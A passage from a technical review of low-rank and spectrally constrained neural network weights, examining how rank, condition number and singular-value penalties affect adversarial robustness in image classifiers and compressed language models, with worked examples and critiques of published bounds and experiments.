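Barsbey and colleagues also replaced the layers of a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with low-rank products. As they lowered the rank, robust accuracy fell faster than clean accuracy, so the drop in clean accuracy does not fully explain the loss of robustness. The same happened in a ResNet18 trained with ordinary weight decay and no fixed Frobenius norm. These experiments used attacks whose perturbations were bounded in Euclidean norm.

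A further experiment tested for universal adversarial examples, in which the same change to the input fools the network on many different images. Here the weights were concentrated in a few neurons instead of a few singular directions. This made the network vulnerable to universal examples as well as ordinary ones. Raising the Frobenius norm alone made it more vulnerable only to ordinary ones. Concentrated weights therefore seem to create weak directions that many images share.

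### Fixing the rank before training

Some methods save memory during training by giving each layer a low rank from the start. Savostianova and colleagues found that this can make the condition number grow sharply. They trained LeNet5 on MNIST with three low-rank methods, each of which removed 80% of the parameters. The condition numbers of the four internal layers grew moderately in the full network but dramatically in the low-rank ones. They attribute this to the remaining singular values growing very large to make up for the missing parameters.

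A later paper, *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), reports a milder case in one layer of VGG16, whose condition number is 1.97 at baseline and 3.38 at low rank.

#### Holding the singular values in a band

Savostianova and colleagues' remedy keeps the rank low but holds the non-zero singular values close together. It stores each weight matrix as W = USVᵀ. U and V each have r perpendicular columns of length one, and S is a small r × r matrix with the same non-zero singular values as W. For a 512 × 512 layer, removing 80% of the parameters leaves a rank of 48. Each training step has four parts:

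1. Update U and V, using only the part of the gradient that points outside the directions they already span.
2. Make the columns of U and V perpendicular again, with length one.
3. Update S by an ordinary gradient step.
4. Compute the singular values of S and their root mean square s. Move any value outside the band from s − ε to s + ε to the nearer edge, where ε = τs / (2 + τ).

The condition number is then at most (s + ε)/(s − ε), which equals 1 + τ. If the retained singular values are 4 and 2, s is 3.16. With τ = 0.1, the band runs from 3.01 to 3.31, so 4 becomes 3.31 and 2 becomes 3.01.

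This resembles two-sided clipping, but the band of allowed singular values shifts as the weights change. It limits the condition number but not the spectral norm, so it can't enforce a Lipschitz bound chosen in advance. The band also stabilises training, because the updates to U and V involve the inverse of SSᵀ, which becomes huge when a singular value is close to zero.

#### Results under FGSM

The table compares this method with ordinary full-rank training, a full-rank method that sets all singular values to 1, and a low-rank method that trains two factors without constraints. Attack sizes are per pixel, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

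| Method | Parameters removed | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attack of 0.06 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attack of 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | 0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Full rank, all values 1 | 0% | 98.7% | 95.0% | 89.7% | 45.1% |
| Plain low rank | 50% | 98.7% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| Band, τ = 0 | 50% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| Band, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
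| Band, τ = 0.5 | 50% | 98.7% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 48.7% |
| Plain low rank | 80% | 98.4% | 86.9% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| Band, τ = 0 | 80% | 98.8% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 42.4% |
| Band, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 90.6% | 37.6% |
| Band, τ = 0.5 | 80% | 98.6% | 92.9% | 88.8% | 37.9% |

Plain low-rank training made both networks less robust. On CIFAR-10, removing half the parameters lowered clean accuracy by less than a point but robust accuracy by almost eight points. The band recovered much of this loss in every setting. With half the parameters removed and τ = 0.1, the network was more robust than the full-rank one on both data sets. With 80% removed, the network was more robust than the full-rank one on MNIST for two of the three values of τ, but less robust on CIFAR-10 for all three.

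The condition number doesn't fully explain these results. The full-rank network with all singular values equal to 1 has the best possible condition number, but on CIFAR-10 it was slightly less robust than an ordinarily trained network. Loosening the band from τ = 0 to τ = 0.1 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10.5 points with half the parameters removed, but lowered it by almost five points with 80% removed. These irregular differences may partly reflect chance. FGSM is a weak attack, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower.

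### Cutting the rank of finished language models

Low-rank compression is also popular for language models, usually after training. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) compressed LLaMA-2 13B and Qwen-2.5 7B by keeping only the largest singular values, enough to make up 70%, 50% or 30% of the sum of all singular values. They compared accuracy on ordinary sentences with accuracy on altered versions that keep roughly the same meaning. They tested plain truncation and two more elaborate methods, and the table gives the drop in percentage points for plain truncation.

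| Model | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Logical inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| 70% of the sum kept | 17.3 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| 50% kept | 19.6 | 9.9 | −3.2 |
| 30% kept | −3.5 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, uncompressed | 0.1 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| 70% of the sum kept | 2.3 | 1.2 | 16.2 |

Across all three methods, compressed versions of LLaMA-2 13B had smaller drops than the original in 19 of 27 comparisons, but on the inference task their drops were larger in six of nine. Asante and colleagues conclude that low-rank compression generally improves adversarial robustness.

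A smaller drop does not necessarily mean higher accuracy under attack, because a model that is already guessing has little accuracy to lose. The negative values in the table, where a model did better on the altered sentences, suggest this may have happened. Compression also harmed the LLaMA model on a test of moral judgement without examples, where keeping 50% of the sum lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 12.8%. The uncompressed 7B model had smaller drops than the 13B model on every task, so the drop may partly reflect a model's ability. The altered sentences came from an existing collection, and an attack designed for the compressed models could be more effective.

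Asante and colleagues attribute the smaller drops to a lower condition number, since the smallest remaining singular value is larger than the ones removed. In the running example, removing the value of 0.5 lowers the condition number from 8 to 4. But the spectral norm is still 4, so the matrix amplifies the worst disturbance as much as before.

### High rank and forgetting

*The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) links high rank to a different kind of robustness: robustness to weight changes during further training. The researchers started with two small transformers that had the same total weight norm and added numbers modulo 67 with perfect test accuracy. They had trained one with AdamW and found the other by a sampling method that favours solutions occupying a large volume of the space of possible weights.

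They then trained each network on its original data plus 500 examples with random inputs and labels. The AdamW network's accuracy on the original test fell to about 75%, while the sampled network's stayed at about 95%. The gap was smaller when the new examples followed an arithmetic rule similar to the original one.

The sampled network had a much higher effective rank than the AdamW network in its attention and feed-forward layers. In the query matrix, for example, it was 96.8, compared with 2.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra directions let the network store new information without overwriting the old.

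This is only a correlation, based on one starting network of each kind. High rank could be a by-product of sampling. A 128 × 128 matrix of independent random numbers has an effective rank of about 103, so the sampled query matrix is close to random by this measure. The experiment did not add random noise directly to the weights or alter the inputs adversarially.

### Why the results differ

Different methods of lowering rank affect the largest singular value differently. The table shows several ways to reduce the running example to rank 2.

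| Method | Singular values | Spectral norm | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Cut after training | 4, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cut, then held in a band with τ = 0.1 | 3.31, 3.01 | 3.31 | 1.1 |
| Soft-thresholding at 1 | 3, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Soft-thresholding, then restoring the Frobenius norm | 4.37, 1.46 | 4.37 | 3 |

Cutting the rank after training does not change the strongest direction, so any gain in robustness must come from removing weaker directions that an attacker could use. A nuclear-norm penalty also shrinks the strongest direction, unless something restores the scale. Barsbey and colleagues deliberately restored it in their MNIST experiments by fixing the Frobenius norm. In an ordinary ReLU network, larger weights in later layers can also restore it. Fixing the rank before training does not limit the remaining singular values, so minimising the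 loss can increase them.

The effect of low rank also depends on the kind of disturbance. Random noise spreads over all directions, so a matrix with fewer strong directions lets less of it through relative to the signal. Nuclear-norm decay probably helped against label noise in *Spectral Weight Decay* by removing weak directions. An adversarial attack can use the strongest direction available near the image, so low rank protects against the attack only if it removes or weakens that direction.

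Barsbey and colleagues note that compression can help and harm robustness at the same time. It can reduce the overall size of the weights and close off directions that contain no data, but it also makes the remaining weights more uneven. They saw both effects with group lasso, a penalty that removes whole rows of a weight matrix much as a nuclear-norm penalty removes singular directions. As the penalty grew, the harm from concentrating the weights in fewer rows eventually outweighed the benefit of shrinking them.

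For adversarial inputs, the evidence against low rank by itself is stronger than the evidence for it. Barsbey and colleagues used a stronger attack than Savostianova and colleagues, and both found that robustness fell more than clean accuracy. The improvements that Langenberg and colleagues found came from small networks, and sparsity and smaller weights may explain much of them. Their finding that adversarial training lowers rank is compatible with the evidence against low rank, since a robust network may need fewer directions even if removing directions does not make a network robust.

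## Can a weight matrix be low-rank and have a flat spectrum?

A weight matrix can be low-rank and have a flat spectrum, in the sense that its non-zero singular values are equal. One with singular values 2, 2, 0 and 0, for example, has rank 2. Training has to combine the two usual constraints to produce such a matrix, because a limit on the largest singular value favours many equal values, while a limit on the sum of the values favours one large value and zeros elsewhere.

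### Where the two norms lead

Over one small training step, the loss changes almost linearly with the weights. If G is the gradient and the step subtracts a matrix X from the weights, the loss falls by roughly the sum of the products of matching entries of G and X. This sum can grow without limit as X grows, so an optimiser has to limit some norm of X, and the choice of norm determines the spectrum of the best step.

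By von Neumann's inequality, which also gave us soft-thresholding, the best X has the same singular directions as G. The sum is then

x₁g₁ + x₂g₂ + x₃g₃ + …

where the xᵢ and gᵢ are the singular values of X and G. If the spectral norm of X can be at most 1, each xᵢ can rise to 1 without affecting the others, so they all do, and X is the polar factor of G. If the nuclear norm can be at most 1, the xᵢ have to share a fixed total. A unit spent on the first direction gains more than a unit spent anywhere else, so the whole total goes there and X has rank one.

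The table shows the best X when G has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 0.5.

| Limit on X | Singular values of the best X | Sum achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm at most 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7.5 |
| Frobenius norm at most 1 | 0.87, 0.43, 0.22, 0.11 | 4.61 |
| Nuclear norm at most 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Spectral norm at most 1, nuclear norm at most 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 |

Limiting the spectral norm to 1 gives a maximum sum equal to the nuclear norm of G, and limiting the nuclear norm to 1 gives a maximum equal to the spectral norm of G. Such norms are called dual, and *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) proves this duality using the polar factor. With two singular values, the points where neither exceeds 1 form a square with its outer corner at (1, 1), and the points where they add up to at most 1 form a triangle with outer corners at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear function on either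 shape reaches its maximum at a corner.

The last row of the table shows how a step can be low-rank and still have a flat spectrum across the directions it uses. No singular value can exceed 1 and their total can't exceed 2, so the best step has singular values of 1 in the two strongest directions and 0 in the others. If the total could reach 2.5, the singular values would be 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. *iMuon* (Li, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) lists an optimiser called NuMuon that combines a spectral and a nuclear limit in this way.

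A polar factor can also be low-rank. If some singular values of G are zero, the best X under a spectral-norm limit isn't unique, because the corresponding directions add nothing to the sum. *Rennala NSGD* (2026) describes all the solutions and uses the one that is zero in those directions. With this choice, the polar factor of a rank-2 gradient has two singular values of 1, and the rest are zero.

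This applies to a single step. Trained weights are the sum of thousands of steps with different gradients, so their spectra are usually less extreme.

### What fewer directions cost

The spectral norm is the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the stable rank. A flat matrix of rank r has a stable rank of r, so with the Frobenius norm fixed at F, its spectral norm is F / √r. With F = 8, cutting the rank of a flat matrix from 64 to 16 raises its spectral norm, which is its worst-case amplification, from 1 to 2. Doing so in ten layers multiplies the Lipschitz bound by 1,024. A flat spectrum gives the smallest spectral norm for a given rank and Frobenius norm, because any other spectrum of that rank has a lower stable rank.

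Lowering the rank need not increase amplification if the Frobenius norm can fall. A rank-16 matrix whose nonzero singular values are all 1 has a Frobenius norm of 4 and amplifies no more than the original did. Whether amplification increases in practice depends on whether training lets the weights shrink or strengthens the remaining directions to compensate.

In *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake plot the singular values of one VGG16 layer and suggest that the low-rank version compensates for having fewer singular values by making the largest ones larger. The ordinary layer has 128 singular values between 0.94 and 1.86, while the low-rank version has 64 between 0.82 and 2.78. Halving the rank of a flat matrix at a fixed Frobenius norm would raise its largest singular value by 41%. Here the largest rose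 by 49% and the smallest fell. Schotthöfer and colleagues add that the difference may be smaller in other layers.

### The condition-number bound

Researchers who combine low rank with a flat spectrum usually justify it by *relative sensitivity*, which compares the proportional change in the output with the proportional change in the input:

(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖) ÷ (‖δ‖ / ‖x‖)

For a single matrix W, the output changes by at most σ₁ × ‖δ‖. If no part of x lies in a direction that W sends to zero, the output's length is at least σᵣ × ‖x‖, where σᵣ is the smallest non-zero singular value. Dividing the first bound by the second shows that the relative sensitivity is at most σ₁/σᵣ, the condition number. In a chain of layers, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so these bounds multiply. For a whole network, Savostianova and colleagues give the bound as the product of the weight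 matrices' condition numbers and a similar factor for each activation function (the non-linear function after a layer).

The bound has one clear advantage over the product of spectral norms: a network can't improve it just by making its weights smaller.

#### A counterexample

Savostianova and colleagues treat the relative sensitivity of a linear function as equal to the condition number of its matrix, computed from the non-zero singular values. This is wrong for low-rank matrices. Take the matrix with 1 and 0 on its diagonal, the input (0.01, 1) and the change (0.01, 0). The change is 1% as long as the input. The matrix deletes the second coordinate, so the output goes from (0.01, 0) to (0.02, 0) and doubles in length. **The relative error has grown about 100-fold, although the condition number is 1.**

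We can correct the bound by multiplying the condition number by ‖x‖/‖Px‖, where Px is the part of the input x that lies in the directions W keeps. In the example, this factor is 100. If the input lies entirely in those directions, the factor is 1 and the original bound holds.

The size of the factor in practice depends on the data. An input in a random direction in 512 dimensions has about 31% of its length in a given 48-dimensional subspace, which would make the factor 3.3. The factor should be smaller after training, because a network that discarded most of its signal would be inaccurate, but neither Savostianova and colleagues nor Schotthöfer and colleagues report it for their networks.

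Full-rank layers can also ignore some input dimensions. A final layer that turns 512 features into 10 class scores ignores at least 502 dimensions, even if it has full rank.

#### Activation functions

The activation functions are a bigger problem. ReLU turns (−1, 0.01) into (0, 0.01), so increasing the second coordinate by 0.01, or 1% of the input's length, doubles the output. The amplification grows without limit as the second coordinate approaches zero. Savostianova and colleagues don't include ReLU in their list of functions with a finite factor, but it is the standard activation function in VGG16, which both groups test.

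The list does include leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. Savostianova and colleagues give it a factor of 1 for slopes up to 1, but they calculate this for a single number. For a vector, the factor can be as large as one divided by the slope. With a slope of 0.1, the input (−1, 0) becomes (−0.1, 0), so adding 0.01 to the second coordinate changes the input by 1% and the output by 10%.

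#### Relative error and the margin

We can infer little about classification from a bound on relative sensitivity, even a valid one, unless we also know the margin. Suppose a network gives two classes scores of 5.1 and 5.0. The vector of scores has a length of 7.14, and moving it by 0.071 can produce a tie. A relative change of 1% can therefore be enough to change the prediction, even in a network with a relative sensitivity of 1.

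The product of condition numbers is best read as a reason to expect flatter spectra to help, but it does not certify any of the networks in these experiments.

### Counting the zeros

Whether a low-rank matrix can have a flat spectrum depends on how the condition number is defined, and papers on this subject use two definitions. Savostianova and colleagues and Schotthöfer and colleagues divide the largest singular value by the smallest non-zero one, so a low-rank matrix can have a condition number as low as 1. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, include the zero singular values, which makes the condition number of every low-rank matrix infinite.

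| Singular values | Ignoring zeros | Counting zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 4, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | infinite |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 1, 1, 0.001, 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A flat low-rank matrix is perfectly conditioned if the condition number excludes zero singular values, and as badly conditioned as a matrix can be if it includes them. The first definition gives the worst case over inputs in the retained directions, while the second covers all inputs, including those that the matrix maps almost to zero.

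Neither definition of the condition number describes the absolute effect of a disturbance well. If the last two matrices in the table share their singular directions, their outputs for any input differ by at most 0.001 times the input's length, so they would be almost equally easy to attack. But their condition numbers are 1 and 1,000 by the definition that ignores zeros. A very small singular value harms a classifier only if the useful signal lies in the corresponding direction.

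### Penalising the spread of the singular values

Savostianova and colleagues force the non-zero singular values into a band at every step. Schotthöfer and colleagues use a penalty instead, and their algorithm sets the rank of each layer. Their method uses the same factorisation, W = USVᵀ, so the penalty only needs to act on the small matrix S.

If m is the mean of the squared singular values, the penalty is

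R = √[(σ₁² − m)² + (σ₂² − m)² + … + (σᵣ² − m)²]

This penalty is the standard deviation of the squared singular values multiplied by √r, so it is zero only when the singular values are all equal. It pulls them towards their own root mean square, whereas soft orthogonality pulls them towards 1.

For singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, m is 5.31 and R is 12.7. The gradient for each singular value is 2σ(σ² − m)/R, so a gradient step of size 0.05 changes the values to 3.66, 2.02, 1.03 and 0.52. The step shrinks the largest value and slightly raises the others, which lowers the condition number from 8 to about 7.

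The step also lowers the Frobenius norm from 4.61 to 4.34. Halving every singular value divides R by four without changing the condition number, so training can reduce the penalty partly by shrinking the weights. Some of the benefit may therefore come from ordinary weight decay.

Schotthöfer and colleagues prove that the condition number is at most exp(R / (√2 × σᵣ²)). The proof starts from a classical inequality between the variance of a set of numbers and their range, which gives σ₁² − σᵣ² ≤ √2 × R. For nearly flat spectra the bound is good. With singular values of 1.1, 1, 1 and 0.9, the true condition number is 1.22 and the bound is 1.28. For the running example, though, the true value is 8 and the bound is about 10¹⁵. The exponential causes the problem, and the proof doesn't need it. Dividing the inequality by σᵣ² and taking a square root gives

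condition number ≤ √(1 + √2 × R / σᵣ²)

which is 8.5 for the running example.

#### Choosing the rank during training

Each round of their algorithm, RobustDLRT, has three stages:

1. Add the gradients of U and V to U and V as extra columns, and make all the columns perpendicular with length one. This doubles the number of available directions.
2. Train the enlarged S for several steps (ten in the experiments) on the ordinary loss plus β times the penalty, keeping U and V fixed.
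3. Compute the singular values of S and discard the smallest, as long as the Frobenius norm of the discarded part stays below a set fraction of the total. The experiments used fractions from 0.05 to 0.1.

The penalty and the last stage partly conflict. If the spectrum is perfectly flat, discarding k of the n equal singular values removes a fraction √(k/n) of the Frobenius norm, so a threshold of 0.1 allows the algorithm to discard less than 1% of them.

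This hardly affected compression in the experiments. For VGG16 on aerial photographs, the algorithm removed 95.8% of the parameters with the penalty and 95.3% without it. This is probably because the new directions start with singular values of zero, where the penalty's gradient is also zero. Only the loss can make these values grow, and the algorithm can easily discard any directions that the loss doesn't strengthen within ten steps.

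The method depends on keeping the columns of U and V perpendicular. LoRA, a common method, trains two unconstrained factors, so a penalty on a small core matrix would not control the singular values of their product. With about 96% of the parameters removed, a penalised LoRA version of VGG16 had a clean accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 94.6% for RobustDLRT.

For convolutional layers, the penalty acts on a reshaped part of the kernel, so it doesn't directly flatten the spectrum of the layer itself.

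#### Results

Schotthöfer and colleagues took three networks pretrained on ImageNet (VGG16, VGG11 and a vision transformer) and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on UCM, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 classes of land use. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs under a single-step attack of size ε = 0.3. The second column is for the penalised network.

| Network and data | Parameters removed | Uncompressed | Low rank | Low rank with penalty |
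|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, UCM | 95.8% | 54.96% | 43.39% | 53.30% |
| VGG11, UCM | 94.6% | 39.45% | 28.92% | 32.85% |
| Transformer, UCM | 87.9% | 89.71% | 62.45% | 69.94% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 34.97% | 28.74% | 32.77% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 31.76% | 21.59% | 30.77% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 32.09% | 30.32% | 38.05% |

Compressing the weights to low rank reduced accuracy under attack in all six cases, and the penalty recovered at least some of the loss each time. It recovered 86% of the loss for VGG16 on UCM but only 27% for the transformer on the same images, leaving the transformer almost 20 points below its uncompressed version. Only the transformer on CIFAR-10 ended up more accurate under attack than its uncompressed version. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of the uncompressed network throughout.

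In these comparisons, only the compressed networks had the penalty. Schotthöfer and colleagues also applied it to the uncompressed VGG16 on UCM. With β = 0.1, accuracy at ε = 0.3 rose to 68.0%, almost 15 points above the compressed network with the penalty. **A flatter spectrum therefore helped at full rank too, but low rank still greatly reduced accuracy under attack when both networks had the penalty.** The benefit depended on the penalty's strength, and β = 0.01 lowered accuracy under attack to 48.9%. The effect on clean accuracy is unclear because it was 92.5% with β = 0.1, and the paper gives both 92.4% and 94.4% for the unpenalised network.

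#### How much the attacks can prove

Because the attack takes only a single step, the true robust accuracies could all be much lower, and the networks could even rank differently.

The attack used for the table has another weakness. It divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies the result by ε, so it fixes the largest change to any input value but not the Euclidean length of the whole change. Suppose one network's gradient has 100 equal entries, and another's has one entry of 1 and 99 of 0.1. At ε = 0.3, the attack makes a change of length 3 to the first network's input and 0.42 to the second's. If a penalty concentrated the gradient in a few pixels, the network would seem more robust only because the attack was smaller.

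Two other attacks take five steps each. One of them, Jitter, rescales the class scores before computing its loss, so large scores can't make the gradient vanish. Under Jitter on UCM at ε = 0.045, VGG16's accuracy was 85.1% uncompressed, 67.4% with low rank and 79.8% with low rank and the penalty. The three versions ranked in the same order as under the single-step attack for all six combinations of network and data, which makes the ranking more believable.

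The results for Mixup, the other five-step attack, are much less convincing. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.75, the penalised VGG16 classified 81.3% of the altered images correctly, compared with 16.1% for the uncompressed network. With the same β, the penalised network's accuracy was only 32.8% under the single-step attack, even though that attack allowed much smaller changes. Mixup clearly missed adversarial examples that exist, so the 81.3% is high because the attack is weak.

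Schotthöfer and colleagues also chose the best β separately for each attack, whereas someone deploying a network has to pick one value without knowing the attack. On UCM, the VGG16 results come from networks with β = 0.075 for the single-step attack, 0.2 for Jitter and 0.15 for Mixup.

Under standard FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of size 0.006, the compressed and penalised VGG16 reached 54.2% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for the uncompressed network and 47.6% for the plain low-rank one. The paper also lists 50.2% for Savostianova and colleagues' band at half the parameters, but that figure comes from another publication, so differences in training may explain the gap.

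Adversarial images made for the uncompressed VGG16 mostly failed against the compressed one. At ε = 1, accuracy on these images was 33.2% for the original network, 76.0% for the low-rank network and 84.8% for the low-rank network trained with the penalty. An attacker who knew about the compression could train a similar low-rank network and make adversarial images for that instead.

### Pruned networks

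Pruning sets individual weights to zero. It doesn't aim for low rank, but it lowers the rank when it empties enough rows or columns. Feng and colleagues argue that heavy pruning makes networks fragile because it drives up the condition number, and they present a theorem to support this. In the notation used here, it is

L ≤ 2 × condition number × spectral norm

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores.

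**The theorem's bound is weaker than one from a simpler argument.** The proof treats the network as a single matrix. For any matrix, a change of length d in the input changes each score by at most the spectral norm times d, and the difference between two scores by at most twice that, so L is at most twice the spectral norm. The theorem's bound also includes the condition number, which is never below 1 and so can only weaken the bound. For the matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, the simpler bound is 8 and the theorem's is 64. For a low-rank matrix, whose condition number Feng and colleagues treat as infinite, the theorem gives no bound.

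Feng and colleagues use the inequality to argue that if pruning reduces the norm of the weights while L stays the same, the condition number has to rise. But L can't exceed twice the spectral norm, so it can't stay the same once the spectral norm falls below half of L's original value. For example, multiplying a matrix by 0.1 divides both L and the spectral norm by ten and doesn't change the condition number.

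Feng and colleagues' "condition number constraint" penalises the sum over layers of log(0.0001 + squared Frobenius norm). They point out that the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the top singular value, so penalising it keeps that value down. But the gradient is a multiple of W, so each step on the penalty shrinks all the singular values by the same percentage and leaves the condition number unchanged. The penalty is a form of weight decay that gets stronger as the weights get smaller.

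The experiments are more useful than the theory because they include AutoAttack. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. HYDRA and MAD are earlier pruning methods. All the networks were adversarially trained.

| Weights removed | HYDRA | MAD | Feng and colleagues, no penalty | Feng and colleagues, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.2% | 49.5% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
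| 95% | 47.5% | 47.6% | 45.6% | 53.5% |

Without the penalty, Feng and colleagues' pruning method was about as good as the earlier ones with 90% of the weights removed and slightly worse with 95% removed. The penalty added 4.2 points at 90% and 7.9 at 95%, so it accounts for the whole advantage. They also plot lower condition numbers for networks trained with the full method. The penalty alone does not change the shape of the spectrum, but the loss may have, as with ordinary weight decay. The experiment can't separate the effect of conditioning from that of smaller weights. It shows that a network can lose 95% of its weights and still resist a strong attack fairly well if it is trained on adversarial examples.

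### Low rank with spectral control in 2026

Recent work on language models aims to train low-rank networks efficiently and without instability. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, write each weight matrix as W = ABᵀ and train only the two thin factors. The effect of an update on W then depends on how the factors are scaled. Multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 leaves W unchanged, but the same update to B then changes W ten times as much. In one attention layer trained with AdamW, the spectral norm of the update to W was 10 to 30 times as large as in a full-rank model.

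Their method, Spectron, replaces the update to each factor with its approximate polar factor and multiplies it by

ρ = η / (‖A‖ + ‖B‖ + 1)

where η is the learning rate and the norms are spectral. The combined change to W has a spectral norm of at most ρ(‖A‖ + ‖B‖) + ρ², which is below η whenever ρ is less than 1. If both factors have a norm of 4 and η is 0.01, ρ is 0.0011 and W changes by at most 0.0089.

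With Spectron, a low-rank model with 454 million parameters matched the validation loss of a full-rank model with 780 million, using the same training compute. In a smaller model, the spectral norm of W stayed under control for 8,000 steps, while it grew explosively with AdamW. But Spectron doesn't cap the weights themselves, and it has no mechanism for keeping their non-zero singular values close together.

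*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares low-rank pretraining methods by tracking the effective rank and stable rank of the weights, and the gap between their two largest singular values. These measures would reveal if a low-rank model had come to rely on a single dominant direction, which might not be clear from its prediction error alone.

Li and colleagues instead deal with the problem of scale by measuring the size of an update in a way that doesn't depend on how the product is split between its factors. They use this measure to derive a version of Muon for matrices of fixed rank, whose guaranteed speed of convergence depends on the rank but not on the condition numbers of the factors. Savostianova and colleagues introduced their band partly because poor conditioning can destabilise low-rank training, and an optimiser like this may make the band unnecessary for that purpose. The spectrum of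 the trained weights would still need separate control if the network has to withstand attacks.
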